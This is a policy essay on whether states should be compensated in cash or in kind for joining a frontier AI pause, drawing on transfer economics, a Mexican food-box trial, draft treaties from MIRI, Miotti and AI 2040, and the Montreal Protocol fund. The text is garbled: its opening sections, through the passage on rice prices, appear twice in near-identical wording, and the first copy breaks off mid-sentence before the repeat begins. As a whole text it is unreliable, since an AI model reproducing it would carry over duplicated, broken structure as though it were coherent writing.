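# Cash or in-kind benefits as compensation for pausing frontier AI

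## Who would bear the cost of a pause, and how cash differs from payment in kind

A frontier AI pause is an agreement among states to stop training AI models more capable than those that already exist. No states have signed one. Training creates or improves a model by running very large quantities of data through thousands of chips to gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. A pause does not restrict inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, and many chips can be used for either. This causes much of the difficulty in deciding how to compensate anyone, because compute given for inference could also be used for training.

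Hospitals, software firms and students would keep using existing models when a pause began, though draft agreements differ on exactly what they would restrict. People would lose the gains they had expected from future models, and three groups could ask for compensation.

Developing countries would lose future benefits from AI. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and at the current rate of improvement about 590 million still will in 2030, according to figures collected in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Only 17% of the targets behind the UN's Sustainable Development Goals are on track for 2030. More capable AI might help by raising productivity in important sectors. Some economists the report cites expect a modest effect on growth, while others think very rapid growth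 within a decade is plausible enough to plan for.

The gains from frontier AI also might not have reached poor countries soon. People need hardware and a reliable internet connection to use AI, and some analyses suggest that rich countries would benefit more, or earlier. But software spreads more easily than machinery, and people in most countries can already use the main chatbots. A developing country's loss from a pause is therefore the difference between what future models would have brought it and what existing models still can, and nobody has a good figure for either.

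Countries that export chips or chipmaking equipment would lose sales. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines, are the obvious claimants. Their customers would still want hardware for inference, so they would lose orders for training and any growth that buyers had planned. Exporters could document at least some of this loss from their order books. Investors in data centres would earn lower returns, because they invested expecting demand for compute to keep rising, and their buildings and chips would be used less.

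### The forms a payment can take

A cash transfer is money that the recipient may spend as it chooses. Money tied to an approved project is a project grant, which falls between cash and payment in kind. An in-kind benefit is a good, service or right given instead of money, such as access to a model, computing time or technical know-how. A purchase guarantee, a promise to buy a set amount of chips or computing time at a set price, also counts as in kind here because the recipient must deliver the chips or computing time to earn the money.

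Most work on these options for AI comes from research on benefit sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI to other countries. Dennis and colleagues sort the possibilities by what a rich country or company would share: the resources for developing AI (compute, data, training methods, skilled people), access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds. Compensation for a pause is narrower, because it is given in exchange for consent to a restriction. But it resembles one motive for benefit sharing in their report, which is to make benefits conditional on a country's compliance with safety rules.

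In a shorter post with the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis compare the three options. Financial proceeds leave recipients the most freedom but are hard to organise, and may do little for a country that wants a part in developing the technology. Access looks easier to arrange but needs safeguards against misuse. Shared development resources do the most for a country that wants its own AI industry, but they lead to proliferation, the spread of the means to build or misuse dangerous AI. Sharing these resources would be much more awkward under a pause than it is today, because they are the inputs that the agreement exists to control.

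### Why economists start from cash

*Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2008), a survey of the research, points out that nearly all countries redistribute a good deal in kind, through health care, schooling, housing and food. In the United States in 2002, about 93% of public support for children came in kind, counting public schools. Economists have traditionally found this puzzling because a simple theoretical argument favors cash.

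Suppose a recipient divides income *I* between a good *g*, which sells at price *p*, and everything else, *x*. A cash transfer of *T* lets the recipient choose any combination for which *x* + *pg* = *I* + *T*. If the government instead spends *T* on a fixed quantity of the good, gives it to the recipient and prevents resale, they can still choose any of those combinations except the ones with less of the good than the government supplied. Recipients who would have bought at least that much anyway are exactly as well off as with cash, while those who would have bought less would prefer the money. In this setting nobody is better off with the good than with cash, and if recipients must take a fixed package without topping it up, as with a free flat of a given size, nearly everybody is worse off.

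Cash is worth its face value to the recipient, and a good is worth what the recipient would have paid for it. The part of a gift that replaces purchases the recipient would have made anyway is worth its full market price, because it saves the recipient that money. Economists call this part *inframarginal* and the rest, which is worth less than its market price, *extramarginal*.

The ban on resale matters because, as Currie and Gahvari note, a good that people can freely resell is effectively the same as cash. If a ministry could quietly sublet its account with a computing provider, the account would work like a cash transfer but take more administration.

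### Five ways a good can beat cash

The argument for cash depends on five unstated assumptions: the good costs the giver its market price, the good is on sale, the giver knows who deserves help, prices don't change, and the giver doesn't mind what the recipient buys. If any of these is false, payment in kind may be better.

The cost assumption is the simplest to relax. If the giver can supply a good for much less than its market price, the recipient may prefer the good to the cash the giver would have spent on it, even if they value it below the market price. Spare capacity is the obvious example, and a pause could create a lot of it.

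If a company refuses to release a model, or a government forbids the export of a chip, the recipient cannot buy it with any amount of cash. Dennis and colleagues observe that export controls already limit the spread of advanced chips. The budget-line argument does not apply to a good with no price. A licence to buy such a good could cost the giver very little money and still be worth more to the recipient than any cash payment on offer. The giver's main burden would be the risk it was trying to avoid by withholding the good.

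Giving goods instead of cash can also discourage false claims. If a government offers cash to people who are badly off, everybody has a reason to claim to be badly off. A good that appeals mainly to the intended recipients prevents some of these claims. If the good appeals to everyone, the government can make it less attractive, for example by lowering its quality or slowing the application process, provided this burdens pretenders more than genuine recipients. Currie and Gahvari describe a model with rich and poor people whose incomes the government cannot see. Once the redistribution is large enough to tempt the rich to pose as poor, the best policy gives the poor less of the good than they would choose for themselves, because a smaller ration hurts an impostor more than it hurts a genuine recipient.

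Losses from a pause seem especially easy to exaggerate, because any finance minister could say that the economy had been about to grow rapidly. An offer of computing time for clinics and schools should attract fewer false claims than money would, at least from governments that already have plenty of compute.

The fourth consideration is the effect on local prices. Cash raises demand and can push prices up. Goods that arrive from outside also raise demand, by making people richer, but they add supply too. The size of the effect depends on competition. A standard model has *N* sellers, each with unit cost *c*, and demand *p* = *d* − *Q*, where *p* is the price, *Q* is the quantity sold and *d* measures the strength of demand. The price settles at (*d* + *Nc*)/(*N* + 1), and a change Δ*d* in the demand facing the sellers moves it by a proportion Δ*d*/(*d* + *Nc*). The price hardly changes when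 there are many sellers, but a gift of goods can noticeably lower it when there are only two or three.

A good also keeps its usefulness when prices move. The International Growth Centre's *In-kind transfers as insurance* reports that when the market price of rice in India rises by 10%, the chance that a household falls below its minimum calorie requirement goes up by 1.1 percentage points, which amounts to 13 million more households. Poor and rural families account for the whole effect. A ration of rice protects them and a fixed sum of money does not. I would be wary of carrying this over to AI, where prices have been going the other way:

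## Who would bear the cost of a pause, and how cash differs from payment in kind

A frontier AI pause is an agreement among states to stop training AI models more capable than those that already exist. No states have signed one. Training creates or improves a model. Engineers run very large quantities of data through thousands of chips, and the computation gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. A pause still allows inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, and many chips can do either. This overlap causes much of the difficulty in deciding how to compensate anyone, because compute provided for inference may also be used for training.

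When a pause began, hospitals, software firms and students would keep using the models they already had, though draft agreements differ on exactly what a pause would cover. People would lose the gains they had expected from further development, and three groups could ask for compensation.

Developing countries would forgo future benefits from AI. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and at the current rate of improvement about 590 million still will in 2030, according to figures collected in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Only 17% of the targets behind the UN's Sustainable Development Goals are on track to be met by 2030. More capable AI might help by raising productivity in important sectors. Some economists cited in the report expect a modest effect on growth,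 while others think very rapid growth within a decade is plausible enough to plan for.

It is also unclear whether the gains would have reached poor countries soon. People need hardware and a reliable internet connection to use AI, and some analyses suggest that rich countries would benefit more, or earlier. But software spreads more easily than machinery, and people in most countries can already use the main chatbots. A developing country's loss from a pause is therefore the difference between the benefits it would have gained from future models and those it can still get from existing ones, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

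Countries that export chips would lose sales. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines, are the obvious claimants for compensation. Their customers would still want hardware for inference, so they would lose orders for training and any growth buyers had planned. Exporters could document at least some of this loss from their order books. Investors in data centres would earn lower returns, because they invested expecting demand for compute to keep rising and their buildings and chips would be used less.

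### The forms a payment can take

A cash transfer is money that the recipient may spend as it chooses. Money tied to an approved project is a project grant, which falls between cash and payment in kind. An in-kind benefit is a good, service or right given instead of money, such as access to a model, computing time or technical know-how. A purchase guarantee is a promise to buy a set amount of chips or computing time at a set price. It also counts as in kind here, because the recipient is paid only if it delivers.

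Most thinking about these options for AI comes from work on benefit sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI to other countries. Dennis and colleagues sort the possibilities by what a rich country or company would share: the resources for developing AI (compute, data, training methods, skilled people), access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds. Compensation for a pause is narrower, because it is offered in exchange for consent to a restriction. But it resembles one motive for benefit sharing in their report, which is to make benefits conditional on a country's compliance with safety rules.

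In a shorter post with the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis compare these approaches. Financial proceeds leave recipients the most freedom but are hard to organise, and may do little for a country that wants to help develop the technology. Access looks easier to arrange but needs safeguards against misuse. Shared development resources do most for a country that wants its own AI industry, but they also spread the means to build or misuse dangerous AI. Sharing them becomes much more awkward under a pause than it is today, because the agreement exists to control compute and training methods.

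### Why economists start from cash

In their survey of the research, *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, Currie and Gahvari (2008) point out that nearly all countries redistribute a good deal in kind rather than in cash, through health care, schooling, housing and food. In the United States in 2002, about 93% of public support for children came in kind, including public schools. Economists have traditionally been sceptical of this on theoretical grounds.

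Suppose a recipient has income *I* and divides it between some good *g*, which sells at price *p*, and everything else, *x*. A cash transfer of *T* lets the recipient choose any combination for which *x* + *pg* = *I* + *T*. If the government instead spends *T* on the good, hands it over and prevents resale, the recipient can still choose any of those combinations except the ones with less of the good than the government supplied. Recipients who would have bought at least that much are as well off as with cash, while those who wanted less would rather have had the money. If recipients must take a fixed package and can't top it up, as with a free flat of a given size, nearly everybody is worse off than with cash.

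Cash is worth its face value to the recipient, while a good is worth what the recipient would have paid for it. Economists call the part of a gift that replaces purchases the recipient would have made anyway *inframarginal*. This part is worth its full market price because it saves the recipient that amount. The rest is *extramarginal* and is worth less than its market price.

The ban on resale matters because, as Currie and Gahvari note, a good that people can freely resell is for practical purposes the same as cash. If a ministry could quietly sublet its account with a computing provider, the account would in effect be a cash transfer.

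### Five ways a good can beat cash

The argument for cash depends on five assumptions: the good costs the giver its market price, it is for sale, the giver knows who deserves help, prices do not change, and the giver does not mind what the recipient buys. If any one of these is false, payment in kind may be better.

If the giver can supply a good for much less than its market price, the recipient may prefer it to the cash the giver would have spent, even if they value it below the market price. Spare capacity is the obvious example, and a pause could create a lot of it.

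Cash cannot buy a model that a company refuses to release or a chip that a government bars from export. Dennis and colleagues observe that export controls already limit the spread of advanced chips. A licence to buy them could cost the giver very little money and still be worth more to the recipient than any cash payment on offer. By granting the licence, the giver would mainly be accepting the risk that the restriction was meant to avoid.

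Giving goods instead of cash can also help separate genuine claimants from pretenders. If a government offers cash to people who are badly off, everybody has a reason to claim to be badly off. A good that appeals mainly to the intended recipients attracts fewer false claims. If a good appeals to everyone, the giver can discourage false claims by lowering its quality or slowing the application, provided this burdens pretenders more than genuine recipients. Currie and Gahvari model rich and poor people whose incomes the government cannot see. Once the redistribution is large enough to tempt the rich to pose as poor, the best policy in the model gives the poor less of the good than they would choose, because a smaller ration hurts an impostor more than a genuine recipient.

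Losses from a pause seem especially easy to exaggerate, because any finance minister could say that the economy had been about to take off. An offer of computing time for clinics and schools should attract fewer false claims than an offer of money, at least from governments that already have plenty of compute.

Cash raises demand and can push local prices up. Goods that arrive from outside also raise demand, by making people richer, but they add supply too. The size of the effect on prices depends on competition. In a standard model of a market with *N* sellers, each with unit cost *c*, demand follows *p* = *d* − *Q*, where *Q* is the quantity sold and *d* measures the strength of demand. The price settles at (*d* + *Nc*)/(*N* + 1), and a change Δ*d* in the demand facing the sellers moves it by a proportion Δ*d*/(*d* + *Nc*). The price therefore barely changes when there are many sellers,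 but a gift of goods can noticeably undercut them when there are only two or three.

A good also stays useful when its price changes. The International Growth Centre's *In-kind transfers as insurance* reports that when the market price of rice in India rises by 10%, the chance that a household falls below its minimum calorie requirement rises by 1.1 percentage points, or 13 million more households. Poor and rural families account for the whole effect. A ration of rice protects them from price increases better than a fixed sum of money does. With AI, cash could easily be the safer form of payment. Clare and colleagues note that the price of access to advanced models has been falling rapidly. If that continued, a promise of a fixed number of computing hours would lose value, while the same cash would buy more each year.

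Governments paying for a pause would probably care most about the remaining reason, which is that goods are harder to divert than cash. Currie and Gahvari give an example in which half the population earns 525, half earns 100, and every good costs 1 per unit. The rich get some satisfaction from the poor's consumption of one particular good. The best plan taxes each rich person 125 and gives each poor person 125 units of that good. A poor person given 125 in cash instead would buy only 112.5 units of it. Under the preferences they assume, the gift is worth about 123.6 to the recipient, which is 1.4 less than the cash, while a rich person would pay about 2.6 for the extra consumption. In a pause, the payers' concern about how the recipient uses the compensation would be less benevolent and much stronger, since unrestricted money could pay for the chips and engineers of a secret training run.

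Compensation in kind gives the payer only limited control because it is fungible, meaning that aid for one purpose frees the recipient's own resources for another. Suppose a health ministry has budgeted 40 for running medical models and receives computing time worth 60. It can now spend its 40 on anything. The gift constrains the ministry only through the extra 20 of computing time, which it would not have bought and values least. A payer who wants tight control therefore has to give something the recipient would hardly have bought, which makes for poor compensation.

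An in-kind benefit frees up money only if the recipient could otherwise have bought the good. That money is dangerous only if someone will sell the recipient the means of training, and a working pause would have to police those sales anyway. But the good itself may be dangerous. A recipient given physical chips for inference may be able to train on them, and a giver cannot recall model weights once somebody has copied them.

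### A trial with boxes of food

The best direct comparison of cash and goods comes from an experiment in Mexican villages. In late 2003 Mexico's government started the Programa de Apoyo Alimentario, which trucked monthly boxes of food to poor households in about 5,000 very poor rural villages. For the experiment, it chose 208 villages in eight southern states and randomly assigned half to receive the food, a quarter to receive 150 pesos a month in cash, and a quarter to receive nothing. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) used data from 194 of these villages, where on average 89% of households were eligible.

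The box held staples such as corn flour, rice, beans, oil and powdered milk, plus a few extras such as lentils and canned fish. It would have cost about 206 pesos, or 20 US dollars, in village shops. The government paid about 150 pesos wholesale and set the cash payment equal to that cost. This was an odd decision, but it makes the trial useful for comparing what a giver achieves by spending the same amount on food or cash.

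Cunha (2014), in *Testing Paternalism*, found that the box did not distort households' total food consumption, because they would have eaten that much food anyway. It did change how much they ate of individual foods. Cunha and colleagues report that 116 pesos' worth of the box replaced food that households would have eaten anyway, while 35 pesos' worth was extra consumption of the supplied foods. Households did not eat the remaining 55 pesos' worth and presumably resold it, which the rules allowed. Powdered milk made up more than a third of the box's value, and the trucks brought in over eight times as much of it as the villages would otherwise have consumed. Households in the cash villages spent 17% of the money on the foods in the box, 50% on other food and 33% on things other than food.

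These numbers amount to a measurement of fungibility. More than half of the box simply freed household money for other uses.

To value the whole box, Cunha and colleagues assume that recipients value the 90 pesos' worth of food they would not have bought at a third of its market price. The box is then worth 116 + 30 = 146 pesos to them, almost the same as the 150 pesos of cash. The government estimated that delivery cost 30 pesos per box and 20 pesos per cash payment. Including delivery, food provided 146 pesos of value for 180 pesos of spending (81%), compared with 150 for 170 (88%) for cash. This comparison is sensitive to the assumed one-third valuation, and the two would tie if households valued the surplus food at a little under half its shop price. The 27% wholesale discount was about enough to offset the waste in the box, but not enough to make food clearly better than cash.

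Prices moved roughly as the theory predicts. Compared with villages that got nothing, shop prices of the supplied foods fell by 3.7% in the food villages and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.2% in the cash villages. The 3.9% gap between food and cash villages is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), and it did not fade over the 8 to 22 months that the data cover. Cunha and colleagues found a gap only in villages where local shops appeared to have market power, and there it was 5.5%.

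This mattered little for the average household. In the poorer and more remote half of the villages, lower prices under the food programme were worth an additional 28 pesos a month to consumers, about 14% of the transfer, but the estimate is so noisy (p = 0.51) that it should carry almost no weight. Families who grew food also seem to have done better with cash, because cheap food from outside competes with what they sell. A gift of foreign computing time could compete with a local data-centre owner's business in the same way.

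### From households to states

Price is a stronger argument against payment in kind for states than it was in Mexico, because donors often require a recipient country to buy from the donor's own firms. The standard estimate, from Catrinus Jepma's 1991 work for the OECD, the rich countries' economic forum, is that tying aid in this way raises the price of the goods by roughly 15 to 30%. Mexico's government, by contrast, bought wholesale at a discount. A computing package that a rich country designed partly to keep its own cloud companies busy could also be overpriced.

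The trial's accounting applies reasonably well to states, since it still makes sense to ask how much of a gift replaces planned purchases, how much is surplus and whether the recipient can sell it. Other parts of the trial apply poorly. A village is a small, partly closed market, but a country that can rent computing time from abroad faces something closer to a world price, so a gift should move prices there much less. A household also acts more or less as a single consumer, while a state contains many groups with separate budgets. Cash paid to a treasury may never reach the people who lost out, whereas computing time given to universities will at least reach the universities.

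The larger difference is that a state can do harm by refusing the offer, whereas a poor family refusing the programme could not. A government that thinks the offer is poor can stay outside the pause, so the package has to be attractive by that government's own valuation, however sensible it looks to the payer. The government will also consider who controls the supply. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones. For example, the host of a foreign data centre can switch off another country's computing time. Future instalments of cash can stop too, but the payer cannot take back money already paid, which helps the recipient and makes the agreement harder to enforce.

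### An example with computing time

Suppose a block of computing time has a list price of 100. A pause has left the giver's chips idle, so supplying the block costs only 30, mostly for electricity and staff. The recipient would have paid 60 for it.

| What the giver provides | Cost to the giver | Worth to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time on idle chips | 30 | 60 |
| Cash payment of 30 | 30 | 30 |
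| Cash payment of 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Computing time bought at list price | 100 | 60 |

For the same outlay of 30, the recipient gets twice as much value from computing time as from cash. Matching that benefit in cash would cost the giver 60. The list price doesn't affect this comparison, and a giver who announced the package as compensation of 100 would overstate its value to the recipient by 40. If the giver had to buy the time, cash would be better. With a tied supplier charging Jepma's premium, the giver would pay 115 to 130 for something worth 60 to the recipient.

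The result depends on the chips staying idle. If their owners cut the rental price to 50 and found customers, giving the block away would cost the giver 50 in lost rent. The recipient could rent the same block for 50, so the gift would save it only 50, and cash would do just as well. A ministry with poor connections and no engineers might also value the block at 20 rather than 60, and would then prefer the 30 in cash. If the giver has to spend more than 30 to make sure nobody uses the block for training, the gift costs more than the 60 in cash that would have satisfied the recipient equally well, though the giver might also want to monitor how the cash is used.

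## What drafted agreements to halt AI offer to countries that join

Idle computing time may cost little to offer as compensation, but a government would weigh it against everything else in the agreement. Researchers have drafted several agreements to halt AI. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, is built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI's governance team published in November 2025, contains a complete treaty text with commentary. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to hold AI back until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which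 might take decades.

### What the MIRI draft forbids and leaves legal

The draft caps how much computation may go into a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). Training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Larger runs need approval and monitoring, and nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A lower ceiling applies to further training of models that predate the agreement, because anyone can already download and modify many of them.

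| Size of the training run (FLOP) | New model | Further training of an older model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

Approval requires written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and developers may use only techniques from an approved list. For scale, 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP.

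The upper limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download). A member country therefore could not legally train its own equivalent of a model that its citizens can already download. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

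This burden would fall unevenly, because American and Chinese companies would keep the large models they already have, while a country without one would give up the chance to build it. That country would also need consent from both the United States and China to train even a mid-sized model in its own language. It could still adapt a downloaded model, up to the lower ceiling. The coalition's technical agency could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considered safe, even above 10^24 FLOP, unless the United States or China objected.

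People could still use existing models, and factories could still make chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a declared and monitored facility. Scientists could keep working on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, but not on making general-purpose AI more capable.

### What members would get

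The main benefit in the treaty text is permission to own AI chips in quantity. Sales between members are approved by default, while sales to non-members are refused by default. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe being able to make and own chips without provoking a response from other states as a positive incentive for members. Those responses start with sanctions and extend, as a last resort, to sabotage and air strikes, so part of the benefit is protection from the coalition's own threats.

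An incentive of this kind can get a country to join without compensating it for the pause. Suppose a country expects to gain 100 from AI over the next decade if nobody pauses, 70 if it joins the coalition, and 40 if it stays outside, without new chips and with its AI services shut out of foreign markets. It would join without any payment because 70 is more than 40, but it would still be 30 worse off than if nobody had paused, so full compensation would require paying it 30.

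The threat is much weaker against a country that uses little AI. If its gains are 10 without a pause, 8 inside the coalition and 7 outside, membership is worth only 1, and a bill of 2 for inspections would keep it out. MIRI recognises this problem in a later post on states that stay outside the agreement. Monitoring is expensive relative to a small country's economy, and such a country has less of an intelligence service to build on. MIRI therefore proposes technical assistance for lower-income members, whose costs wealthier members would share. The founding members would also do much of the early monitoring, when it costs most.

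The same post proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications. This is the closest thing in MIRI's work to the gift of computing time in the earlier example. But the data centres would still belong to their present owners rather than the coalition, so some government would have to buy the time or order a company to supply it.

It is also unclear whether countries that stay out would lose access to AI chips. The draft bars chip sales to them, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could still remotely rent chips in member countries, under monitoring. The coalition could ban these rentals too, and could block outsiders from using members' AI models online. If it allowed the rentals, a country could stay out and rent the same computing time at the market price, so membership would offer at most a discount on that time.

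Denying chips to countries outside the agreement puts more pressure on those that would have bought many, but it works slowly on any that already own a large stock. MIRI expects those chips to wear out and become obsolete. It also proposes banning imports of outsiders' AI services and restricting raw materials for their AI industries. It wants the leading members to use trade and access to AI technology to get countries with many advanced chips to join.

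The treaty paper briefly mentions two other inducements. One is security, though the paper does not say what form it would take. The other is the money countries could save by pooling resources instead of running separate national AI programmes, which the paper suggests in an appendix on how the agreement might develop in stages. Neither includes a right to use the best existing models, and under Article XIII members get access to a model they did not train only if its owner agrees.

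### Whether the MIRI draft includes cash

None of the fifteen articles provides for a payment to a member state. The payments that Scher and colleagues discuss would mostly go to people and companies rather than governments. Governments might buy chips outright, or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. They might also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. The US constitution would require the government to compensate owners if it seized private chips. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues also consider rewards for whistleblowers, but warn that these could look like paying citizens to betray their own country.

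Some provisions would save governments money. The members of the Executive Council, which runs the coalition, would fund its regular budget, and at first only the United States and China would sit on the Council. Other countries in the coalition would therefore owe nothing toward that budget. They would still have to set up an agency to police research and, within 120 days, find every large chip cluster on their territory. The cost-sharing in MIRI's later post might cover some of this. But reimbursing a country for these costs would not replace the growth it expected from better AI.

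The proposal acknowledges that the agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but it doesn't put a figure on compensation, in cash or in kind. The draft sets exact training limits and defines the exact size of a monitored cluster, but neither it nor the later post specifies how much computing time or assistance a member would receive, or for how long.

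A new member also couldn't be sure of keeping the benefits it joined for. The Executive Council could cap the world's annual production of AI chips and amend the treaty by agreement among its own members, while other countries could only make recommendations. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, the Council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. A promise of computing time is worth less to a country if two other governments can rewrite it without that country's vote, a problem that money paid on signing would not have.

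### A treaty that would ban existing models too

An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), set the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and required governments to regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP. But its ban covers possessing and using AI systems above the ceiling, as well as developing them. Read literally, the ban would outlaw the 50 to 100 large models that existed by mid-2025, so it is stricter than a frontier AI pause.

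A ban on using large models would rule out one of the most obvious forms of compensation, which is giving hospitals and other users access to them. Countries could still be offered smaller models or money, but the treaty contains no specific offer of either. In the single sentence of Article VII, members promise to work in good faith on ways to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world. The article sets up no fund and gives no deadline.

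On the other hand, countries other than the United States and China would have more of a say under Miotti's treaty, which gives no state a special position. All members would meet at least once a year to review the treaty and would negotiate together over an international agency to enforce it. A country more concerned about other members changing the terms than about getting immediate benefits might prefer it to MIRI's.

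### AI 2040 and the sharing of research

A third plan would mostly slow AI development instead of stopping it. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this proposal, called Plan A, developers keep improving their models under supervision, except during one pause, and make their research public. Other countries would lose less than under a full halt, so they would need less compensation.

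A co-author of Plan A, replying to a critic, stressed that under the plan more companies in more countries would have frontier AI, and that the public could see more of how developers train their models. Dennis and colleagues class published research as a development resource, one of their three categories, and copying a training method costs almost nothing. MIRI's draft, by contrast, forbids members to publish or teach prohibited research.

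Published methods are of little use to a country without the chips to apply them. Plan A would also ban further advanced open-weight models, so such a country would have to get new models through someone else's monitored computers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the monitoring would make it technically easy for governments to read almost anything people ran through those computers. A foreign ministry would surely value monitored access less. Plan A's author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of this computing were private.

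The critic's main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between nations. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider this acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. In general, governments in the scenario ban practices that most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's view weighted by its bargaining power. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength.

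The author answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and had deliberately kept it loose. The author invited anyone with a better design to propose it, and said that even a loose agreement would be better than none. The critic replied that the looseness was a reason to expect governments to refuse. China might also object to giving other democracies real votes, since they could outvote it.

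This exchange is about who decides what to ban, but the division of the gains is just as uncertain. If bargaining power determines safety decisions, it will probably also determine who gets computing time and on what terms. Another commenter on the same essay argues that the powers carrying out such a plan could always agree on a version that excludes everyone else. The author's reply is reasonable as a comparison with an uncontrolled race, but it gives a third country little reason to sign, because that country needs to know what it will receive.

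### How sharing can speed up a race

Sharing development resources has another drawback. In their model of races to build risky technology, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found that sharing technology can intensify a race by narrowing the gap between the leader and a follower. For example, if one country is four years behind, skipping safety tests will not win it the race, so the leader has time to be careful. If the leader then shares chips and training methods and the gap shrinks to six months, skipping tests could decide the race for either side.

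During a pause, the leaders' advantage lasts only as long as others need to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates are based on where countries stood in 2025, and the critic of Plan A puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. With both countries paused, the coalition would have roughly a couple of years to find and stop a serious project elsewhere, and every training method or uncontrolled chip it gave away would shorten that time.

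Letting a clinic use a finished model does much less to narrow the gap. It still carries some risk, because a capable model might help someone do AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance that research much, but they expect monitoring to get harder as capabilities grow. Models have improved a good deal since then. Sharing financial proceeds with other states would transfer no technology, but neither MIRI's draft nor Miotti's treaty proposes it.

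### Why the drafts lean towards benefits in kind

Scher and colleagues never raise the possibility of paying states in cash, probably because they expect countries to sign mainly out of fear, once they understand the dangers of AI. This seems plausible for a state that could build superintelligence itself. But a country with no chance of doing so gets most of the protection whether it joins or not, as long as the powerful countries stop, so even a frightened government could hold out for better terms.

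The coalition's controls on AI would also make it almost automatic to offer benefits in kind. The coalition has to track chips and monitor large clusters anyway, so letting members keep using them adds little cost. This permission could be worth more than any likely cash payment to a country that wants chips, but very little to one whose clinics lack electricity. MIRI's post describes technical assistance too vaguely to show whether it would meet that need.

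Another attraction of chips is that the coalition can take them back. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council could order a country that broke the rules to give up AI hardware. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and let the coalition remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Chips also last only a few years, so a gift of them gradually loses its value. The draft is much stricter about chipmaking equipment. Even sales between members would need the Council's unanimous consent, because a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. These terms help with enforcement but make the benefit less attractive to the recipient, since a country that built its hospitals and tax offices around foreign computing would find it harder each year to leave.

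The security case against cash is that it could pay for secret training. This case would be weak if the coalition tracked every chip sale, but present controls fall far short of that. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Physical chips given as compensation could be diverted in the same way. The security argument therefore supports giving countries time on monitored clusters, but it doesn't show that chips are a safer payment than money.

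It doesn't rule out project grants either. A coalition could pay for power lines or nurses, neither of which can train a model.

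## The Montreal Protocol fund: money for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, has paid for projects of this kind since 1991. Under the treaty, countries are phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. Developing countries were only starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers, and they did not want to pay to solve a problem richer countries had mostly caused.

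When the parties met in London in June 1990, Finland's environment minister told them at the opening that a major task was to make money and technology available to developing countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The parties agreed to set up what became the Multilateral Fund. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, donors' contributions would be additional to other aid, and the fund would meet all "agreed incremental costs" of complying with the treaty.

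### What counts as an incremental cost

*The Multilateral Fund* (Reed, 2011), a presentation from the fund's secretariat, defines incremental costs as the difference between the status quo and the world's environmental objective. For a factory, these are the extra costs of having to stop using a chemical. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes the costs of converting or replacing a plant, paying for patents and royalties, retraining staff, importing substitutes, and leaving machinery idle or retiring it early. Applicants should choose the most cost-effective option, and the fund takes account of any savings from the change. It covers higher running costs only for a transition period.

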